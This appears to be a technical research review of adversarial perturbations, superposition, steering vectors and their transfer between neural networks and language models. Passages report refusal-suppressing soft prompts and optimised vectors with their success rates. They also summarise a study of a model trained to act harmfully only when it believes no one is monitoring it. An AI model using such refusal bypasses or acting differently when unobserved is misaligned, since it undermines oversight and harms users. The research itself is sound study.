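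The attacks that PGD found had an average cosine similarity with the predicted attacks of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of about zero. The match is not very surprising, because the formula for the predicted attacks is the gradient of the score difference, which PGD follows. The formula would hold in a linear network with or without superposition.

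Varying the amount of superposition provides stronger evidence. In a network with as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any size tested. This network was as linear as the others, so linearity alone did not make it vulnerable. In networks with five dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 87.2% with two classes per dimension to 33.5% with four. When the researchers forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

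The overlaps between feature directions also determine how well an attack on one network transfers to another. Rotating the hidden space changes the directions but not their dot products, so two networks with the same overlaps have the same best attack on the input. Whether separately trained networks learn the same overlaps depends on the data. Features that often occur together would interfere often, so training tends to arrange them to limit that interference.

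When the features were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. Making features occur in pairs raised transfer to 33%. When neighbouring classes in a fixed cycle tended to occur together, the arrangements became nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

Transfer is therefore weaker evidence for predictive features than the image experiments might suggest. Correlations in the data can give two networks the same overlaps, and an attack on those overlaps will transfer even if it mostly changes evidence for unrelated classes. Attacks that don't transfer, like Nakkiran's, could exploit overlaps specific to one training run. Because interference could explain both outcomes, that account is harder to refute unless researchers measure the overlaps independently, as Stevinson and colleagues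 did.

### Vision transformers

The same researchers trained vision transformers (image classifiers built from transformer layers) with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared how much the perturbation changed each class score with how much that class's direction overlapped with $w_t - w_s$. They left out the source and target classes, which would match automatically.

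| Width of the narrow layer, relative to the number of classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two lists, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Correlation between the two lists, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

Some correlation is expected, since any attack that moves the final activation along $w_t - w_s$ must change the other scores in proportion to their overlaps. But the result does show that attacks move the activation roughly along this direction, even after the perturbation has passed through 12 nonlinear layers.

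In the bottom row of the table, where the layer is widest, the overlaps barely predict the attack's structure, yet attacks with an $L_\infty$ limit of 2/255 still reduce accuracy to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures to show that lost capacity does not cause the vulnerability, because accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1% as the layer widened. But reducing interference among the class directions did not make the classifier robust either, which limits what that interference can explain. The remaining vulnerability might come from interference in earlier layers or from non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

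Interference can also appear without a built-in narrow layer. When the researchers increased weight decay on CIFAR-10, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the activations' variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Melamed and colleagues' theorem implies that weight decay should also weaken dormant pathways, so it may suppress that source of strange perturbations while strengthening interference.

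### A position between features and artefacts

If interference explains a perturbation, the network does use the affected readout on natural inputs, and the features that feed into it all occur in natural data. However, as Stevinson and colleagues write, an attacker can activate features "in combinations natural data never produces".

Ilyas and colleagues consider a feature fragile when its predictive signal is small compared with the allowed perturbation. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust or fragile, depending on how much its direction overlaps with those that affect the decision. Giving a network more dimensions should therefore reduce vulnerability caused by interference, but it would not make a faint predictive pattern in the data any harder to reverse. The toy networks behaved as the interference account predicts. The vision transformer results are inconclusive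 because the researchers widened only one layer.

The interference account also needs to explain why networks trained on relabelled adversarial images can classify clean ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. This explanation is incomplete, because if the features in an attack towards "cat" overlap with the cat direction only by accident, learning them would not help a new network classify clean photographs.

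There are two ways to fill the gap. One is that an attack along the row $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \dots)$ also strengthens the target's own feature, whose entry, 1, is the largest in the row. With five features per dimension and evenly spread overlaps, that entry accounts for about a fifth of the perturbation's squared length, which might be enough for a new network to learn from.

Alternatively, the overlaps may not be accidental. In the vision transformers trained from scratch, similar classes such as cats and dogs had similar directions, and the pattern of overlaps was much the same across training runs. Features that overlap with "cat" might therefore be more common in pictures of cats, and the perturbation would then contain a non-robust feature in the 2019 sense. Gorton and Lewis did not retrain toy networks on attacked inputs, which could have distinguished between these possibilities.

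### From inputs to activations

In all of these experiments, the attacker changes the input and so can affect the readout only through the features the network computes from it. Someone who edits activations can change the readout directly. In the earlier example, adding the code direction with length 1.6 raises the code readout by 1.6. The mixture of 2,048 unrelated features raises it by the same amount but has a length of about 2.8, if the features are otherwise unrelated to one another. The mixture would therefore have no advantage in a search that limits length.

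At the layer where a readout acts, interference is just a component along that readout, so the mixture would not be a concept-free route either. Its dot product with the code direction is 1.6, a cosine similarity of about 0.58, and anyone who measured the code readout would see it rise.

Interference is a more plausible explanation when the perturbation is added several layers earlier. A vector perpendicular to the code direction might slightly activate many units in later MLPs, and the outputs of those units could add up along the code direction. The vector would look unrelated to code at the layer where the researcher added it, but the code readout would rise in later layers. A test at the later layer could detect this. The toy networks can't show whether it happens, because each has only one hidden layer. Gorton and Lewis argue that interference can build up from layer to layer, but they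 don't trace this buildup in their ResNet18 measurements.

The closest evidence from language models comes from *Signal in the Noise*, which maps interference in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. The paper uses sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features that interfere despite having unrelated meanings, then intervenes on prompts, tokens, features and neurons and measures the change in next-token probabilities. The interventions show that interference can affect a language model's output, but they do not show that an unrestricted gradient search relies on it. Language models may also correct small errors in their activations, which would weaken an attack made of many tiny contributions.

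### Readable neurons and the residual stream

Part of the original case for superposition in real networks came from individual neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. In this literature, a neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this evidence. For example, a well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata concluded that it detects a V shape.

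Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. "One main job" is a fairly broad category. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself".

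Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron they describe, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, responds both to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to the biblical evangelist John. Each time, it adds the token "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do.

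These findings do not rule out superposition in the residual stream. An MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons preferred coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no such coordinates, and its features can overlap even if every MLP neuron is readable. Neurons can also look mixed without superposition. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024) notes, this happens when features are perpendicular but their directions don't line up with individual neurons.

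Neurons can be readable even when their output directions overlap. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. GPT-2-XL has 307,200 neurons but only 1,600 residual stream dimensions. Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, the eigenvalue argument above implies that their output vectors would have a root-mean-square cosine similarity of at least 0.025.

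Some of that overlap is harmless, since several neurons may contribute the same concept. But interference is unavoidable with more than 1,600 distinct concepts, and a language model probably needs far more.

Interference also depends on how many neurons are active at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold. More active neurons add more terms to the interference sum, although larger models also have more dimensions to spread them over.

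Understanding the parts of a model individually doesn't guarantee understanding their combined effect either. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind warns in the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that a neuron with an innocent meaning could play a harmful role in combination with others. An interference attack would be an extreme case, in which thousands of individually understandable contributions produce a reading that none of them explains.

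Cammarata argues that networks group related things together in neurons instead of packing unrelated things wherever they fit. If the same is true of directions in the residual stream, most large overlaps will link related concepts, and a perturbation that exploits them will often contain patterns that predict the behaviour on natural inputs.

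## Transfer experiments: whether a perturbation works on other models and prompts

Two image classifiers that start from different random weights have little in common except their training data, so if a perturbed image fools both, the perturbation has probably changed a pattern that both learned from that data. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer this way, and Crawford and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they score an attack by its effect on four other networks. Transfer can also have another cause, since toy networks trained on correlated data can develop the same overlaps between features, and attacks on those overlaps also transfer.

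The reasoning assumes that both networks receive the same change. This is true of pixel perturbations, but separately trained models don't share activation coordinates, so a vector that lies along a feature in one model may point in an unrelated direction in another.

### Copying a perturbation between rotated networks

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, work this out for two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first turns an input $x$ into an activation $\phi(x)$ with $H$ coordinates and computes a score with a readout $w$, so that $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$. The second uses rotated activations and a readout rotated to match:

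$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w.$$

The rotations cancel, so the two networks give every input the same score, and input attacks transfer perfectly between them.

Suppose an attacker instead adds $\delta$ to the activation. The first score changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $\tilde w\cdot\delta = w\cdot(Q\delta)$. The strongest $\delta$ of a given length points along $w$, and the share of its effect that survives in the second network is

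$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. For a random rotation, $R$ is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.012. A perturbation that raises the score by 10 in the first network typically raises or lowers it by about 0.12 in the second. The chance that even a tenth of the effect transfers is below three in a billion.

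Copying a contrastive vector $\mu_+-\mu_-$ into the second network also gives a nearly random direction, because the difference between the two mean activations there is $Q^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$. The two networks still use the same features in the same way, so the failure of a copied perturbation doesn't show that it was an artefact.

Rotation is a reasonable model of how language models differ. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, consider transformers that rescale the residual stream to a fixed size before each layer uses it. They prove that the weights can compensate exactly for a change of coordinates only if the change is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform rescaling. Separately trained models may also differ in what they compute, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

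### Experiments without a map

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They searched for a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another class, and added it either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers. The pixel perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the original ones. The activation perturbations mostly failed on new networks, except for occasional partial success at the earliest layer. Larger perturbations had more effect on the original network but did not transfer any better, and optimising a perturbation on up to seven networks at once did not improve transfer either. This is what we would expect if each network's activations used unrelated coordinates, because a vector fitted to seven networks would then carry no information about an eighth.

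The language-model experiments used soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed before the input in the position of word embeddings. Eighty such vectors were trained to weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, then given to other models with activations of the same width. Across eight models in three width groups, the transferred prompts mostly did not increase harmful output. Repeated runs on a single model varied widely in success, so some of the failed transfers may come from weak attacks.

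Soft prompts did transfer consistently among closely related models. The researchers tested 13 of these, a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters and 12 checkpoints from fine-tuning it on three datasets. When two of the 13 models processed the same text, their activations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which texts produce similar activations in each model. Rotating one model's activations doesn't change the score. Some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99, although their cosines were near zero. These models seem to arrange the texts in similar ways but in different coordinates, though a few directions with very large variance can dominate the score.

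The vision-language models gave a similar result. Each has a projector, a small network that converts image features into vectors for the language model. Earlier studies found that images optimised to attack one vision-language model did not work on others. Gupta and colleagues found that no two of their models had similar activations just after the projector. When they optimised perturbations at that point, against the language model alone, the attacks transferred. Text attacks also transferred, with success rates from 0 to 100% depending on the receiving model.

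However, transfer between related models is weak evidence that a perturbation relies on useful features. Fine-tuned models keep most of their base model's weights, including any dormant pathways and whatever remains of its random initialisation, so an artefact would transfer between them too.

Transfer also isn't guaranteed. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, then copied them between variants of the same Qwen or Llama model. Each result was scored as a share of the gain from the receiving model's own vectors. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the base model's vectors scored 0.94 in the instruction-tuned version. In the 7B models, the mathematics version's vectors scored $-0.34$ in the instruction-tuned version, lowering its performance.

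### Carrying vectors through a learned map

A fair test first has to learn how two models' coordinates correspond. The usual method is to run both models on the same texts and fit

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b.$$

A perturbation is a difference between two activations, so the constant $b$ cancels and $\delta_A$ becomes $M\delta_A$. In the rotated networks, the correct map is $M = Q^{-1}$, which restores the perturbation's full effect because $\tilde w\cdot(Q^{-1}\delta) = w\cdot\delta$.

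Several groups have carried contrastive vectors across models in this way. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between models of different sizes from the same family. They took vectors that change the language of a reply and moved them from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, where they worked well for some languages and poorly for others. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also uses contrastive vectors from a small model to steer a larger one. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map to the two models' output word vectors instead of their activations, and finds that the transferred vectors mostly show trends similar to those of the originals. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* reports successfully transferring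 vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on text unrelated to the concepts tested. For truthfulness and sentiment, the mapped contrastive vector had 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. The maps predicted activations less accurately on the concept texts than on neutral ones, which may account for part of the loss. An optimised vector that kept half its effect would therefore transfer about as well as some ordinary concept vectors.

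Sadeghi and Becker also transferred probes, which are directions used to detect a concept instead of to steer. These kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. Probes need a different transfer rule because they are applied to activations of model $B$, which must first be converted to the coordinates of model $A$. If $M_{B\to A}$ is the map from $B$ to $A$, a probe $w_A$ becomes $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$.

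This distinction creates a problem for optimised vectors, which are readouts used as displacements. A search that limits the vector's length finds, to a first approximation, the gradient of the score. Mapping this gradient as a displacement, with $M$, tests whether the same displacement works in the second model. Mapping it as a probe tests whether the second model is sensitive in the corresponding direction. The two rules give the same vector if $M$ is a rotation, but otherwise they can give different vectors.

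### Optimised vectors and maps

No published study appears to have used gradient search to find a steering vector at a hidden layer and then transferred it to an unrelated model through a map fitted on neutral text. One of the closest studies, *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023), trains a steering matrix rather than a vector on GPT2-large and uses a linear map between word embeddings to apply it to models with 124 million to six billion parameters.

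*On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) trains a map that converts one model's soft prompts for use on another, using either prompts already trained on the receiving model or the task itself. A map trained this way can produce the behaviour by itself, so its success is weak evidence about the original prompt. *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts* (2022) avoids this problem by using only the two models' word embeddings to build the map.

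Soft prompts can keep some of their benefit when copied to another model. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes soft prompts trained for object detection on Qwen3-VL-8B and copied unchanged to Qwen3.5-9B. They lost most of their benefit but still did better than a written description of the same prompts on 18 of 20 datasets. A small part of what training had found was evidently shared by the two models and hard to put into words.

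Murphy and Brostow's experiments bear most directly on linear sensitivity. For each word, they computed the direction at a hidden layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many texts. This direction is $J^\top u$, where $J$ is the average rate of change of the final activation with respect to the hidden one and $u$ is the word's readout. It is an averaged version of the gradient that, according to the linear account, a search will exploit.

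For each of 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they fitted one rotation from the first model to the second on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. For each test word, they used the rotation to carry the first model's vector into the second, then compared its side effects on the probabilities of 2,499 other words with those of the second model's own vector. The average rank correlation was 0.78 halfway through the models and 0.72 in late layers, compared with about zero when they shuffled the words before fitting. An unrestricted linear map did only slightly better, at 0.85 and 0.78.

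Some of this agreement comes from the words' readouts, which gave a correlation of 0.68 without the layers in between. Closer to the input, at 20–33% of the models' depth, the readouts alone gave correlations of only 0.44–0.48, compared with 0.85–0.86 for the gradient-based vectors. The models' layers must therefore also respond in similar ways.

Agreement of this kind counts against the idea that a model's sensitivities come mainly from random initialisation, because separately trained models would not then share them. But averaging over texts removes effects specific to one prompt, which a search on a single prompt can exploit. The vectors are also tied to individual words, whereas the ones that need explaining produce whole behaviours.

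### How a map can mislead

A map $M$ between two models' activations can lose a genuine non-robust feature. Ridge regression, the usual fitting method, penalises large entries in $M$. With a penalty of 1 per example, a direction with natural variance $\sigma^2$ keeps only $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ of its length, even if the second model has a perfect counterpart. The wide direction from the earlier examples ($\sigma = 10$) keeps 99% of its length, but the narrow one ($\sigma = 0.5$) keeps only 20%. Non-robust features lie along narrow directions, so the map shrinks them most.

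Mapping a perturbation to a second model can also make an artefact look genuine. Take the earlier vector $0.1c + 0.995n$, where $c$ is a concept direction and the perturbation works through $n$, which is unrelated to the behaviour. If the second model has no counterpart to $n$, the map sends $n$ to zero and only the small $c$ component remains. Sadeghi and Becker, like many others, rescale a mapped vector before using it. Here, rescaling would turn that component into a full-strength concept vector, which would steer the second model even though the original perturbation worked through $n$.

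Researchers can guard against this by removing the known concept direction before they apply the map and reporting how much this shortens the vector. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds controls of equal length: a random direction, a perpendicular one, and one from the wrong layer or source model. The mapped direction passes only if every control has less than half as much effect.

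### Vectors optimised on one prompt

Tests on other prompts avoid the problem of coordinates, because the model stays the same. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, optimised each vector on one prompt and tested it on many. One experiment used a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions only when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. The best vector, optimised on a single prompt where the model behaved well, had these effects on the test prompts:

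| Intervention | Prompts with a harmless choice at baseline | Prompts with a harmful choice at baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the vector | 93.4% became harmful | 15.9% became harmless |
| Subtracting the vector | 1.1% became harmful | 83.4% became harmless |

The model's creators tried a contrastive vector built only from prompts with good behaviour. Both adding and subtracting it made the model choose harmful actions.

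Dunefsky and Cohan also optimised 24 vectors to stop Gemma-2-2B-it from refusing harmful requests. The results depended heavily on the training prompt. The best vector succeeded on 96.9% of test requests, but only three exceeded 70%.

Other groups have found similar generalisation for harmless behaviours. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) reports that a vector optimised on one example reduced a vision-language model's errors on new inputs. In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025), an optimised vector transferred better to languages whose representations were more similar to those of the training language.

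Generalisation of this kind shows that the vector's effect doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one prompt, but it doesn't show which of the two main accounts is correct. If the later layers were exactly linear, the gradient would be the same for every prompt, so a vector optimised on one would work on all of them, even if natural activations didn't vary along it. The decline across languages also fits both accounts, because prompts with similar activations should have similar gradients as well as similar features.

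The monitoring experiment supports a somewhat stronger conclusion. The model answered each scenario with "A" or "B". If the harmful option was sometimes A and sometimes B, a constant push towards one letter could not explain the result, so the vector must have affected a computation that determines which option is harmful, though possibly by an unusual route.

Success on new prompts also depends on the prompts themselves. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, steered models to mention a misleading hint in their written reasoning. They built vectors in four ways, two contrastive and two optimised. In Gemma-3 12B on a set of general-knowledge questions, all four raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. They analysed transfer between datasets and types of hint for the contrastive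 vectors. The effect depended more on the dataset and type of hint a vector was applied to than on those it was built from. A vector may therefore fail on a new prompt because the behaviour is hard to change there.

### Relabelling and retraining with activations

The strongest image evidence came from training new networks on perturbed images with the attacker's labels. An activation version could run as follows:

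1. Run a language model on natural texts that have an outside label, such as whether the source document continues with code, and save the activations at one layer.
2. For each activation, search for a small perturbation that makes the remaining layers produce the opposite behaviour.
3. Label the perturbed activation with that opposite behaviour.
4. Replace the remaining layers with new ones that start from random weights, and train them only on the perturbed activations. A simpler version trains a linear probe.
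5. Test the new layers or probe on natural activations with the outside labels.

This reverses every label, as the fixed targets do in the image experiments. The final score could therefore rise above chance only if the perturbations contain patterns that also predict the label in natural activations. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) uses the same reversal for images. The lower layers stay fixed, so the test needs no map between coordinates.

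The linear version can expose mixtures that a simpler test would miss. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to tell $h$ from $h + v$, where $v$ is a fixed vector. The best such probe is $\Sigma^{-1}v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of natural activations, so it gives most weight to the parts of $v$ along which activations vary least. For $v = 0.1c + 0.995n$, the projection $h\cdot v$ has a correlation of 0.72 with the behaviour because of the small component of $c$. The trained probe relies almost entirely on $n$, and its correlation with the behaviour is about 0.004.

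The same property makes a negative result ambiguous. If $v$ combines a useful feature with an artefact that is easier to detect, the probe will learn the artefact instead of the feature. It would help to test the parts of $v$ separately, and to test a contrastive vector for comparison, which should pass if the method works.

No published study appears to have run this test on a language model's activations. Some work on image classifiers is similar in some respects. In *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2022) added noise to hidden units to sort them into robust and non-robust ones, and found that the resulting features correlated strongly with the network's predictions on attacked images. They did not train a new network on relabelled activations.

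*Feature Purification* (2020) describes freezing a classifier's lower layers and retraining the upper ones from random weights. Even when the lower layers came from a robust network, ordinary training of the upper layers left the classifier with 0% robust accuracy. Retrained upper layers can evidently become fragile, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same perturbations fool the classifier before and after retraining.

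Researchers could test this more simply in language models, without relabelling, by retraining the upper layers on ordinary text and adding the original vector at the same place. A vector that depended on leftover weights in the old upper layers should stop working, while one that moved activations along a useful feature should usually keep some of its effect.

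## Sensitivity measurements: feature directions, optimised directions and random directions

Sensitivity measurements need only one model, so they avoid having to match coordinates between models. A researcher moves an activation along a chosen direction by increasing amounts and records how much a later layer changes. If the model computes with certain directions, it should respond differently to those than to arbitrary ones.

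### Rotating an activation

Adding a vector to an activation changes its length as well as its direction, and the change in length may have effects of its own. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, therefore rotate the activation instead. Let $d_\perp$ be the part of the chosen direction that is perpendicular to the activation $h$, scaled to length 1. Rotating $h$ by an angle $\alpha$ gives

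$$h(\alpha) = \cos\alpha\; h + \sin\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, d_\perp,$$

which has the same length as $h$. They insert $h(\alpha)$ at layer 2, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer has moved. They repeat this on 30 short pieces of web text and take the median. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the movement passes a set threshold, so a small angle means that the model is sensitive to that direction.

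### Activation plateaus

This angle is named for the usual shape of the response. The later activation hardly moves over a range of small angles, then moves a great deal over a short range. The flat part is called an activation plateau. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) describes the same shape on the path between the activations of two different texts, where little changes for most of the way before a sudden "phase change". Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the push and the measurement.

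A purely linear account does not predict a plateau followed by a jump. If the later layers acted as a fixed matrix $J$, a push $v$ would move the later activation by $\lVert Jv\rVert$, and half the push would produce half the movement. Any smooth network is nearly linear over a short enough distance, but on a plateau the slope near the natural activation gives little information about the jump further out. *Characterizing stable regions* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) also found that the flat regions appear much larger than the regions where a network is exactly linear.

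Many studies measure the effect of a push with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have shifted. For small pushes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the push's size, so its curve starts out flat even in a linear model. A flat start in the Euclidean distance is better evidence of a plateau.

Plateaus might be a form of error correction. A network in superposition has to suppress the small false readings that overlapping features cause, and theories of computation in superposition predict that it will do this while staying responsive to real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention that training may simply make a network robust to small disturbances, or that later layers may pull activations back towards a curved surface on which natural activations lie.

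### The GPT-2 studies and the choice of random baseline

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested the predictions that small perturbations to real activations should have little effect on the output, and that pushes towards features should change the output sooner than other pushes. Nobody has a list of GPT-2's features, so they pushed one real activation towards another, reasoning that the difference between the two is a combination of features. The output changed sooner than it did for pushes towards random points.

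*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) used the same design with 1,000 prompts and moved each activation in steps of length 0.5. On average, the steepest change came at step 41 when moving towards a real activation, and at step 52 when moving towards a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Plateaus were also more pronounced around real activations than around random points or artificial activations built from sparse-autoencoder directions.

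Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from an activation $h$ to a target $x$ is $x - h$, so moving along it also removes part of the original activation. They instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$. The effects became smaller, and real activations had hardly more effect than random points with the same covariance. This weakens the evidence for sensitive directions but not for plateaus.

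They also found that sparse-autoencoder directions always had more effect than uniformly random ones. When the random directions had natural covariance, the result depended on how the autoencoder was trained and how sparse it was.

Random directions with natural covariance, which point mostly where activations vary a lot, changed the output more than uniform random directions did. On average, then, GPT-2 responds more along directions that it uses. If training had left strong sensitivity in most unused directions, the uniform ones should have changed the output at least as much. However, an average is weak evidence about the few directions that a search would select. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that the effect of a perturbation in GPT-2 can vary by up to three orders of magnitude with its direction. Gradient estimates matched the real effects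 best for small perturbations and in later layers, so the linear account works better near the output than across the whole model.

### What the exponent measures

A direction may be sensitive without being special to the model. To separate the two, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare each direction with mixtures. They take two perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, rotate activations towards $\cos\varphi\,d_1 + \sin\varphi\,d_2$ for many values of $\varphi$, and find the plateau-breaking angle $\alpha(\varphi)$ each time. Write $r(\varphi)$ for the sine of this angle, which measures the size of the push, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ for its values along $d_1$ and $d_2$ alone. The researchers then fit the exponent $p$ in

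$$\Big(\frac{r(\varphi)}{r_1}\cos\varphi\Big)^p + \Big(\frac{r(\varphi)}{r_2}\sin\varphi\Big)^p = 1.$$

Dividing by $r_1$ and $r_2$ removes any difference in sensitivity between the two directions, so $p$ records only how mixtures compare with pure directions.

If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are equally sensitive, an even mixture splits the push into two components, each $1/\sqrt2$ times the size of the whole. By the formula, the push must then be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as for either direction alone to break the plateau. This factor is 1 when $p = 2$, about 1.05 when $p = 2.3$ and 1.12 when $p = 3$. It approaches 1.41 as $p$ grows, and in that limit the plateau breaks only if one component is large enough by itself.

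The fit comes from a model of the response in which each feature direction $f_i$ has a weight $w_i$ and $F$ is some function of the total:

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot v|^p\Big).$$

With $p = 2$, the sum equals $v^\top A v$ for a single matrix $A$, which has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues. If they are all equal, the response depends only on the length of $v$. If they are unequal, some mixtures of the most sensitive features produce a larger response than the least sensitive features do. In either case, a model cannot be more sensitive to thousands of feature directions than to every other direction.

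Suppose a model has 16,384 equally weighted features, spread as evenly as possible over 4,096 dimensions. For a push of length 1 and $p = 2$, the sum is 4 in every direction. At $p = 2.3$, it is about 1.9 along a feature and 1.3 along a random direction, and at $p = 4$ these values fall to about 1.0 and 0.003. A larger exponent shrinks the contribution of the many small overlaps but preserves that of the one large overlap when the push is along a feature.

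### Results for six kinds of direction

The main measurements are from Gemma-2-9B. The contrastive directions cover 33 concepts, including gender, wealth, ten languages and nine programming languages. The optimised directions come from MELBO, Mack and Turner's search method.

| Directions | Median $p$ | Mean $p$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder, most active | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
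| Optimised (MELBO) | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Uniformly random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

The contrastive result also holds in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Aya families. Across all models, layers, thresholds and measures that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, the median exponent stayed between 2.11 and 2.50. As they rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from 2.4 to 2.0.

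They checked the method on a small two-layer denoising network with known features. True feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6, so the values from language models could come from directions that match the real features only roughly. They place little weight on the toy network's exact numbers because it has an unusual activation function and features that are either on or off.

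An exponent of 2.3 is only slightly above 2, and makes an even mixture of two directions about 5% harder to detect than either direction alone. A linear model with a tilted elliptical contour could produce much the same result. If the two directions push the later activation in slightly opposed directions, with a cosine of about $-0.09$, their mixture also needs to be about 5% larger. Reversing one of the two directions would change the sign of that cosine, so an exponent above 2 in both orientations would rule this explanation out.

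The evidence for optimised vectors is weaker still. Their interval begins at 2.01 and overlaps with that of the random differences. The search may also favour exponents above 2, because it stops at a local maximum of the downstream change, where a small turn towards any other vector should reduce that change. If there is a dip between two such maxima, mixtures of the two vectors will produce a smaller downstream change than either vector alone. This effect is not guaranteed, since the exponents were measured on different texts from those used in the search. Even so, the result shows at most that later layers respond to optimised vectors somewhat as they do to contrastive ones.

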